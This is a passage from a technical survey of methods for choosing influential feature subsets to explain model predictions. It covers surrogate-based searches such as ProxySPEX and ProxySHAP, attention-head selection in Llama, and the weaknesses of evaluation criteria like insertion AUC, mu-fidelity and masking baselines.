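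Sixteen thousand evaluations are still far more than most methods in the earlier sections use, though those methods usually divide the input into fewer parts. Plain greedy search on v would need 32,896 evaluations to order all 256 words, but only 2,515 to choose the first ten. ProxySPEX uses its evaluations to build a surrogate that can be queried about subsets of any size.

### Choosing a subset with the surrogate

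The surrogate makes it possible to search for a whole subset at once. ProxySPEX first converts the Fourier coefficients to AND terms, which gives 3b₁b₂ + b₃ for function A. It then replaces each product with a new variable that must be 0 or 1. For y₁₂ in place of b₁b₂, the constraints are

y₁₂ ≤ b₁, y₁₂ ≤ b₂ and b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1 + y₁₂.

Together, these constraints make y₁₂ equal 1 exactly when both features are present. The surrogate is now a plain sum, and the constraint b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 2 sets the subset size to two. Standard programs for integer optimization can solve such problems exactly. They take exponential time in the worst case, but Butler and colleagues report that the time was negligible with so few terms.

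For function A, the solution is {1, 2}. B becomes 3b₁ + 3b₂ − 3b₁b₂ + b₃ and C becomes 3b₁ + 3b₂ − 6b₁b₂ + b₃, and the solution for both is {1, 3} or {2, 3}. Each solution is the best pair for its function. For a subset of one feature in A, the program returns feature 3, so it is right at both sizes, unlike an ordering.

With an accurate surrogate, the program would also solve the example that Greedy-AS got wrong, in which four features are worth 3 together and four independent ones are worth 0.5 each. It compares whole subsets, so it would select the first group.

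However, the subset that the surrogate scores highest may not be the best for the model. A random mask of 256 words nearly always keeps between 100 and 156 of them. Finding the best ten words to keep or remove therefore requires the surrogate to predict outputs for subsets unlike any in its data. R² doesn't reveal errors on such subsets, because its test masks also keep about half of the features. A search for the maximum may also favour subsets whose value the surrogate overestimates.

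Butler and colleagues did test removal on the explained models themselves. They used each surrogate to pick the r features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change. Removing the features picked with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those picked with LASSO. With the same number of masks (α = 8), SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews. They didn't compare ProxySPEX with greedy search on the model itself, which would have shown how much the surrogate's errors matter.

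### Attention heads

The same method can select parts of a model instead of parts of an input. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They took three layers at a time, giving 96 heads, and defined v(S) as the model's accuracy on 120 history questions when only the heads in S were active in those layers. ProxySPEX and LASSO both used 5,000 random subsets to choose which heads to keep. The subsets took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

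On the other 111 questions, the heads ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than those LASSO chose in the first, middle and last three layers. They also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. But with only 111 questions, the sampling error is about four percentage points for an accuracy near 70 per cent, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

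A later study casts doubt on whether interactions are needed to find important heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LASSO without interactions to find the heads that the same Llama model needs for mathematics. They switched off random sets of heads, with each head off about equally often, and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then switched off the five heads with the largest effects and tested the model on GSM8K and a separate arithmetic dataset.

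| Method | Evaluations | Heads searched | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 | −61.2 |
| LASSO | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 | −61.2 |
| LASSO | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 | −46.1 |

LASSO searched the entire model with 300 evaluations and matched ProxySPEX with 500. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because Bair and colleagues had limited computing power and ran it with a tenth of its original number of evaluations. For 96 heads, 500 evaluations correspond to α = 0.8, well below the range of 2 to 8 in the ProxySPEX experiments. But ProxySPEX also had a much easier search, because they restricted it to layers 14 to 16, which contain the two most important heads. Switching off just those two heads lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points.

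The results also vary between runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, LASSO with 300 evaluations lowers GSM8K accuracy by an average of 52.4 points instead of 41.1, so a one-point difference between the methods is no evidence that either is better.

A case where two heads dominate is ideal for a method that ignores interactions. Bair and colleagues say that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose, and the results support them. But a greedy search that re-scored every head after each choice found five heads that lowered accuracy by 55.4 points when switched off, compared with 47.9 for the five heads with the largest separate effects. Some of that difference may come from interactions, though the greedy search also used 5,120 evaluations instead of 1,024. The ProxySPEX paper tested a different task, choosing a small set of heads to keep rather than five to switch off.

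### ProxySHAP

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, the most direct successor to ProxySPEX, though it was developed independently. ProxySHAP also fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, but the steps after fitting are different.

ProxySHAP computes interactions directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. Each leaf corresponds to a list of features that must be present and a list that must be absent, and Thies and colleagues derive a formula for what that leaf adds to any given interaction. This avoids the factor of 4ᵈ that forces ProxySPEX to cut down deep trees, and it is orders of magnitude faster.

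ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors. It estimates the interactions in the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, then adds them to the trees' interactions. The correction helps with single features, but its random error grows quickly with the order of the interaction. For Shapley interactions of order k, the bound on the variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features because it can make the estimates worse for larger inputs.

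Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and molecules, they report lower errors for ProxySHAP than for ProxySPEX, with few masks and with many. For most of these datasets they could calculate the true interactions, either by evaluating every subset of up to 25 features or because the explained model had a convenient structure. Comparing estimates with the true interactions is a stricter test than R² on random masks. They also explained CLIP's scores for 200 pairs of images and captions. There, ProxySHAP without the correction did better than ProxySPEX on insertion and deletion, and ProxySPEX took about ten times as long.

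Some of ProxySHAP's advantage may come from the settings. Thies and colleagues ran the tree-based methods with default settings, whereas Butler and colleagues tune the depth, number and learning rate of the trees for every explanation. In a test with more than 1,000 features, however, better tree settings improved ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX. In many of the larger datasets, the models being explained are also boosted trees, which suits any method that fits trees, but ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of model.

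Thies and colleagues also tried replacing the trees with an ordinary linear regression that contains every interaction up to the chosen order. The regression was often competitive with the trees and sometimes more accurate. It may therefore be the better choice when there are few enough features to list all the terms, and trees become necessary only when the list is too long.

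## How to tell whether the selected subset is the right one

A subset with a high value can still be a poor explanation. The value may depend on how the search masks features or on luck in searching many candidates, and a different subset may do just as well. The scores researchers usually report reveal few of these problems because they closely resemble what the searches maximize.

### Insertion AUC and the search objective

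Let P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ be the first one, two, …, n regions of an ordering. If all regions have the same area, Gu and colleagues define insertion AUC as

(1/n) · [v(P₁) + v(P₂) + … + v(Pₙ)].

Greedy search on v maximizes the terms of this sum one at a time. The two-sided score in Gu and colleagues' experiments also improves as the deletion AUC falls. They call greedy search the "strongest raw optimizer" for this kind of test.

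A high AUC therefore shows mainly that a search optimizes its own objective well. That is enough to compare two searches with the same objective, such as PhaseWin and plain greedy search. It is weaker evidence that greedy search explains a model better than integrated gradients, which doesn't optimize the curve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar problem with completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the change in the output. Some researchers use completeness to test quality, but methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially.

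### μ-fidelity

Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which their search doesn't maximize directly. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a measure of this kind under the name faithfulness. It draws random subsets S of a fixed size and calculates the correlation between two quantities:

- the sum of the attribution scores of the features in S
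- the drop in the output when S is masked, v(N) − v(N without S).

The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs and two versions of CLIP. IGOS++ uses integrated gradients to optimize a mask.

| Method | Insertion AUC, ViT-L/14 | Deletion AUC, ViT-L/14 | μ-fidelity, ViT-L/14 | μ-fidelity, RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 0.1743 | 0.2101 |
| Plain gradient | 0.4404 | 0.4783 | 0.1881 | 0.2076 |
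| Integrated gradients | 0.4213 | 0.5012 | 0.1887 | 0.2054 |
| IGOS++ | 0.5224 | 0.4149 | 0.1792 | 0.2219 |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 0.1509 | 0.1733 |

On ViT-L/14, greedy search has by far the best insertion and deletion scores, but its μ-fidelity is lower than that of plain gradients. On RN101, its μ-fidelity is slightly higher than that of plain gradients and lower than that of IGOS++. All the correlations are low, and even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the drops.

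μ-fidelity tests whether scores add up correctly, so these results don't show that greedy search chose worse subsets. In functions A and B, the Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Masking one feature at a time in A lowers the output by 3, 3 and 1, so the correlation with the Shapley values is 1. Masking two at a time lowers it by 3 for the pair {1, 2}, which has the highest total score, and by 4 for the other pairs, so the correlation is −1. In B, the correlation is −1 for single features and 1 for pairs. The same scores can therefore get the highest or lowest possible correlation, depending on the subset size. A subset search also produces an ordering, and any scores derived from it are partly arbitrary.

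### Criteria that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common criteria:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in output that the scores predict and the actual drop (lower is better).
- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the selected features remain (lower is better).
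- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed (higher is better).

Any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For function B, leave-one-out gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, so its top feature is 3, while the Shapley values put feature 1 (or 2) first. If infidelity tests one feature at a time, leave-one-out has no error and does better than the Shapley values. It also does better on comprehensiveness, because removing feature 3 lowers the output by 1 and removing feature 1 changes nothing. But the Shapley values do better on sufficiency, because feature 1 alone is worth 3 and feature 3 alone is worth 1.

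Shanklin and colleagues conclude that users have to justify a criterion by the purpose of the explanation. Their main example is the notice lenders in the United States must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. One bank has proposed choosing the list of a fixed length whose reasons have the highest average Shapley value. Because the length is fixed, this is the same as choosing the reasons with the highest individual values, so the list may contain two versions of the same reason.

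### Features equal to the baseline

When these criteria rely on masking, they can't detect whether a feature matters if it already has its baseline value, because masking it leaves the input unchanged. Then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every subset S, so the feature's marginal gains, Shapley value, Banzhaf value and interactions are all zero. Integrated gradients also gives it zero, because it multiplies the average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline.

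Hsieh and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion scores have the same bias as a search that replaces features with a baseline, so they can't reveal which features the search wrongly left out. With a black baseline, selecting the black parts of a dark-coloured dog improves neither the search objective nor the evaluation score. Blurring has a similar effect on parts of an image that are already smooth. Averaging over several baselines reduces the problem, but features close to the typical replacement value still tend to get low scores.

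Greedy-AS searches with adversarial attacks, so it avoids a fixed baseline. Hsieh and colleagues also tested it on insertion and deletion, replacing masked features with random values. These tests are less circular than the robustness criteria that Greedy-AS optimizes, though they are related to those criteria. The next table includes expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

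| Dataset and measure | Greedy-AS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST insertion (higher is better) | 270.75 | 228.64 (expected gradients) |
| MNIST deletion (lower is better) | 94.24 | 113.21 (expected gradients) |
| ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | 183.66 | 150.81 (expected gradients) |
| ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | 219.52 | 143.27 (SHAP) |

Greedy-AS leads on three of the four measures but clearly loses to SHAP on ImageNet deletion. There, its advantage over the plain gradient, integrated gradients and CFX is not statistically significant.

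Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP did best on deletion by finding adversarial artifacts, pixels that easily change the model's output but mean nothing to a person. They note that SHAP's ImageNet explanations look noisy and that earlier work had found deletion to favour such artifacts, but they did not test this explanation. SHAP's insertion score of 28.06 is consistent with it. That score is slightly worse than the 31.73 of a random ordering, so the pixels whose removal destroys the prediction do little to produce it. Removing the same pixels from a second classifier's input could test the explanation. If they were artifacts of the first model, the second model's output should fall much less.

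Hsieh and colleagues tested a different explanation for the generally weak scores of SHAP and integrated gradients. Both methods used a baseline of zero, so an evaluation that uses another replacement value penalizes them for the mismatch. They repeated the evaluation with five fixed replacement values. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Replacement value | Greedy-AS, MNIST | SHAP, MNIST | CFX, MNIST | Greedy-AS, ImageNet | SHAP, ImageNet |
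|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.24 | 213.32 | 137.69 | 219.52 | 143.27 |
| 0 | 252.44 | 66.36 | 840.78 | 234.34 | 181.11 |
| 0.25 | 90.89 | 115.88 | 354.05 | 322.50 | 328.50 |
| 0.5 | 155.59 | 271.11 | 90.50 | 321.11 | 345.84 |
| 0.75 | 176.85 | 481.67 | 89.38 | 262.36 | 279.51 |
| 1 | 223.99 | 647.68 | 101.31 | 191.96 | 207.57 |

On MNIST, the ranking depends on the replacement value. With zero, SHAP is the best of nine methods, Greedy-AS is sixth, and CFX is last, behind even a random ordering. With values of 0.5 or more, CFX is the best. This supports the mismatch explanation, but mismatch doesn't explain why SHAP does so well on ImageNet with random values. Greedy-AS is slightly ahead of SHAP on ImageNet with fixed values of 0.25 or more, so its loss to SHAP also depends on the replacement value. A comparison that uses only one replacement value is therefore weak evidence that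 one method is better than another.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

Even a feature that differs from the baseline may get the wrong score if the model reacts to the mask itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. It correctly predicts "tumour" for a complete scan, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts, although the tumour is still visible. The errors consistently favour "healthy", and they persist when the masks avoid the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

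A search on such a model could select irrelevant patches merely because keeping them makes the scan look more normal. Sridhar and colleagues find that this bias is strongly related to the fraction of the input masked. Greedy forward selection is therefore most exposed to it in the first few steps, when nearly everything is masked.

The proposed remedy, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. It replaces z, the list of raw class scores for a masked input, with Wz + b. The matrix W and the vector b are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input as often as possible. Using a separate correction for each masking rate works better than using one for all rates.

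On the MRI data, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple surrogate model to masked inputs) score better on sufficiency with the corrected model. But this test is also partly circular, because sufficiency scores improve when outputs stay the same after masking, and MCal trains the model to keep them the same. The correction could improve the score even for badly chosen patches, and could hide a real loss of evidence when the mask covers the tumour. Comparing the chosen patches with random ones on the same corrected model would show how much of the improvement comes from the explanation.

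Unfamiliar photographs, like unfamiliar masks, cause problems. Gupta and colleagues report that the insertion and deletion scores of existing subset searches are up to 40 per cent worse on images unlike the training data, such as bird species from another collection. They did not measure how much of this decline comes from the search and how much from the model's weaker recognition of those images.

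### The best of many noisy candidates

Many searches use random replacement values, sampled subsets or adversarial attacks, which make their estimates noisy. Choosing the highest estimate favours features whose errors happen to be positive, so the chosen estimate tends to be too high.

Suppose each of 50 regions truly adds 0.02 to the output, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 2.25 standard errors above zero, so the winning region will appear to add about 0.02 + 2.25 × 0.02 = 0.065, more than three times its true gain. If a search makes ten such choices with new estimates each time and adds up the winning gains, the total will be about 0.64 instead of 0.20. Searching all 1,225 pairs of regions would increase the bias per choice to about 3.3 standard errors.

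Greedy search with one fixed baseline has no sampling noise, because the same masked input always gives the same output. It can still select regions that score well because of that baseline, and their advantage may disappear with a different one.

Statisticians have made the same criticism of stepwise regression, which adds or removes one variable at a time. The usual significance tests assume that the variables were fixed in advance, but stepwise regression uses the same data to choose the variables and to test them. In 1981, Wilkinson and Dallal showed by simulation that a result reported as significant at 0.1 per cent after forward selection was significant only at the 5 per cent level. In extreme cases, stepwise regression has found significant results in random numbers.

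A common way to make selection stricter is to accept a feature only if its estimated effect is at least √(2 ln p) standard errors from zero, where p is the number of candidates. For 50 candidates, the threshold is about 2.8 standard errors. This excludes most features that look important only by chance, but also many with small real effects.

A better way to judge a finished subset is to score it on masks the search hasn't used. In the example, averaging 100 estimates from new masks for the first winner would reduce the standard error to 0.002 and give a result close to the true gain of 0.02. A random subset of the same size, scored on the same masks, is a useful comparison. ProxySPEX also tests on new masks, but it checks the surrogate's predictions over all subsets, while a user of one explanation needs to know the value of the chosen subset.

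Fresh masks remove only the errors that vary between draws. If every mask is black, new black masks will have the same bias, so it helps to use another kind of replacement as well. Fresh masks also don't show whether the search missed a better subset. A simple check is to swap each chosen feature for each unchosen one and see whether the value rises, which takes 400 model evaluations for ten features out of 50. In function A, greedy search on v ends with {1, 3} (or {2, 3}), whose value is 1, and swapping feature 3 for the missing partner finds {1, 2}, whose value is 3. But single swaps can't find a group of four features that has no effect until all four are present, unless the subset already contains at least three of them.

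### More than one subset may be enough

Sometimes there is no single right subset. In function B, {1, 3} and {2, 3} both have the full value of 4, so two searches can return different pairs and both be correct. Hsieh and colleagues show a photograph of two Japanese spaniels in which Greedy-AS concentrates on one dog while other methods highlight both. If either dog is enough for the prediction, one dog is a good subset to keep but not a good one to remove, because the other dog would still support the prediction.

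The number of sufficient subsets can be very large. If any five of ten regions produce the full output, there are 252 sufficient subsets of size five, and none is better than the others. This may explain part of the instability of Greedy-AS, since a small change to the image could move the search from one good subset to another. In *One Explanation Is Not Enough* (2021), Vivswan Shitole and colleagues argued for showing several explanations of an image classification.

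With a surrogate like ProxySPEX's, one can count the alternatives. After the integer program finds the best subset T of size k, one adds the constraint that the next subset may contain at most k − 1 members of T, then solves again. Repeating this on function B finds the two best pairs, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, both worth 4, and then {1, 2}, worth 3. On a real image, the count depends on how much of the output a subset must preserve, and many of the subsets may differ by only one region, so it is often more useful to look for subsets with little overlap.

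Alternatives also matter when the person giving the explanation has an interest in the result. Shanklin and colleagues cite concerns that companies could choose explanations that are hard to contest. For example, a lender with two equally sufficient lists of reasons could send the one the applicant is less likely to challenge.

### Tests with a known answer

Planted interactions avoid many of these problems. The researcher builds a function whose interactions are known, runs each search on it, and compares the results with the best subset. The following example combines the patterns of functions A and B with two independent features:

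- Features 1 and 2 are worth 4 together and nothing apart.
- Features 3 and 4 are duplicates, worth 3 if at least one is present.
- Features 5 and 6 are worth 1 each.

The budget is four features, and the best possible value is 8. The table assumes exact scores, one feature added per step, and ties broken in favour of the lower number. The AUC uses the formula at the start of this section.

| Method | Subset chosen | Value | Insertion AUC |
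|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search on v | {1, 3, 5, 6} | 5 | 5.83 |
| Leaving one out | {1, 2, 5, 6} | 6 | 5.50 |
| Ranking by Shapley or Banzhaf values | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 7 | 5.83 |
| Greedy search on the two-sided score | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 7 | 5.83 |
| Greedy-AS or Greedy PIG | {1, 2, 3, 5} | 8 | 6.17 |

Greedy search on v misses the synergistic pair, leaving one out misses the duplicates, and the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings select both duplicates. Insertion AUC averages over all subset sizes, which obscures some of these differences. Greedy search on v and the Shapley ranking have the same AUC, although their four-feature subsets have values of 5 and 7, respectively. Leaving one out has a lower AUC than greedy search on v but chooses a better subset.

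The function has four best subsets, because either duplicate can be combined with either independent feature. If we accepted only {1, 2, 3, 5}, we would count {1, 2, 4, 6} as half wrong. Comparing the subsets' values avoids this error.

The choice of planted structure can determine which method performs best. This example suits Greedy-AS and Greedy PIG because it contains only pairs, and a large group or a pure parity would give different results. Among the published tests described earlier, the one for iSHAP is closest to this design, but many of its planted groups were easier to find because their parts had some effect alone. A harder test would vary the size of the groups and include some whose parts have no effect alone.

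Planting an interaction in a trained network is more realistic but less certain. A researcher could train an image classifier on pictures whose label depends on two symbols together, but the network might learn a shortcut that uses only one of them or something in the background. The researcher would first have to check the network's outputs on pictures with both symbols, with each one alone and with neither.

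For real images, the alternative is to use few enough regions to evaluate every subset. With 20 regions, this takes about 17 minutes at a thousand model evaluations per second. An exhaustive search finds the best subset of every size for a given value function, so it shows how far the greedy and regression-based searches fall short. The comparison doesn't show whether the value function is a good one, because the best subset also depends on the baseline.
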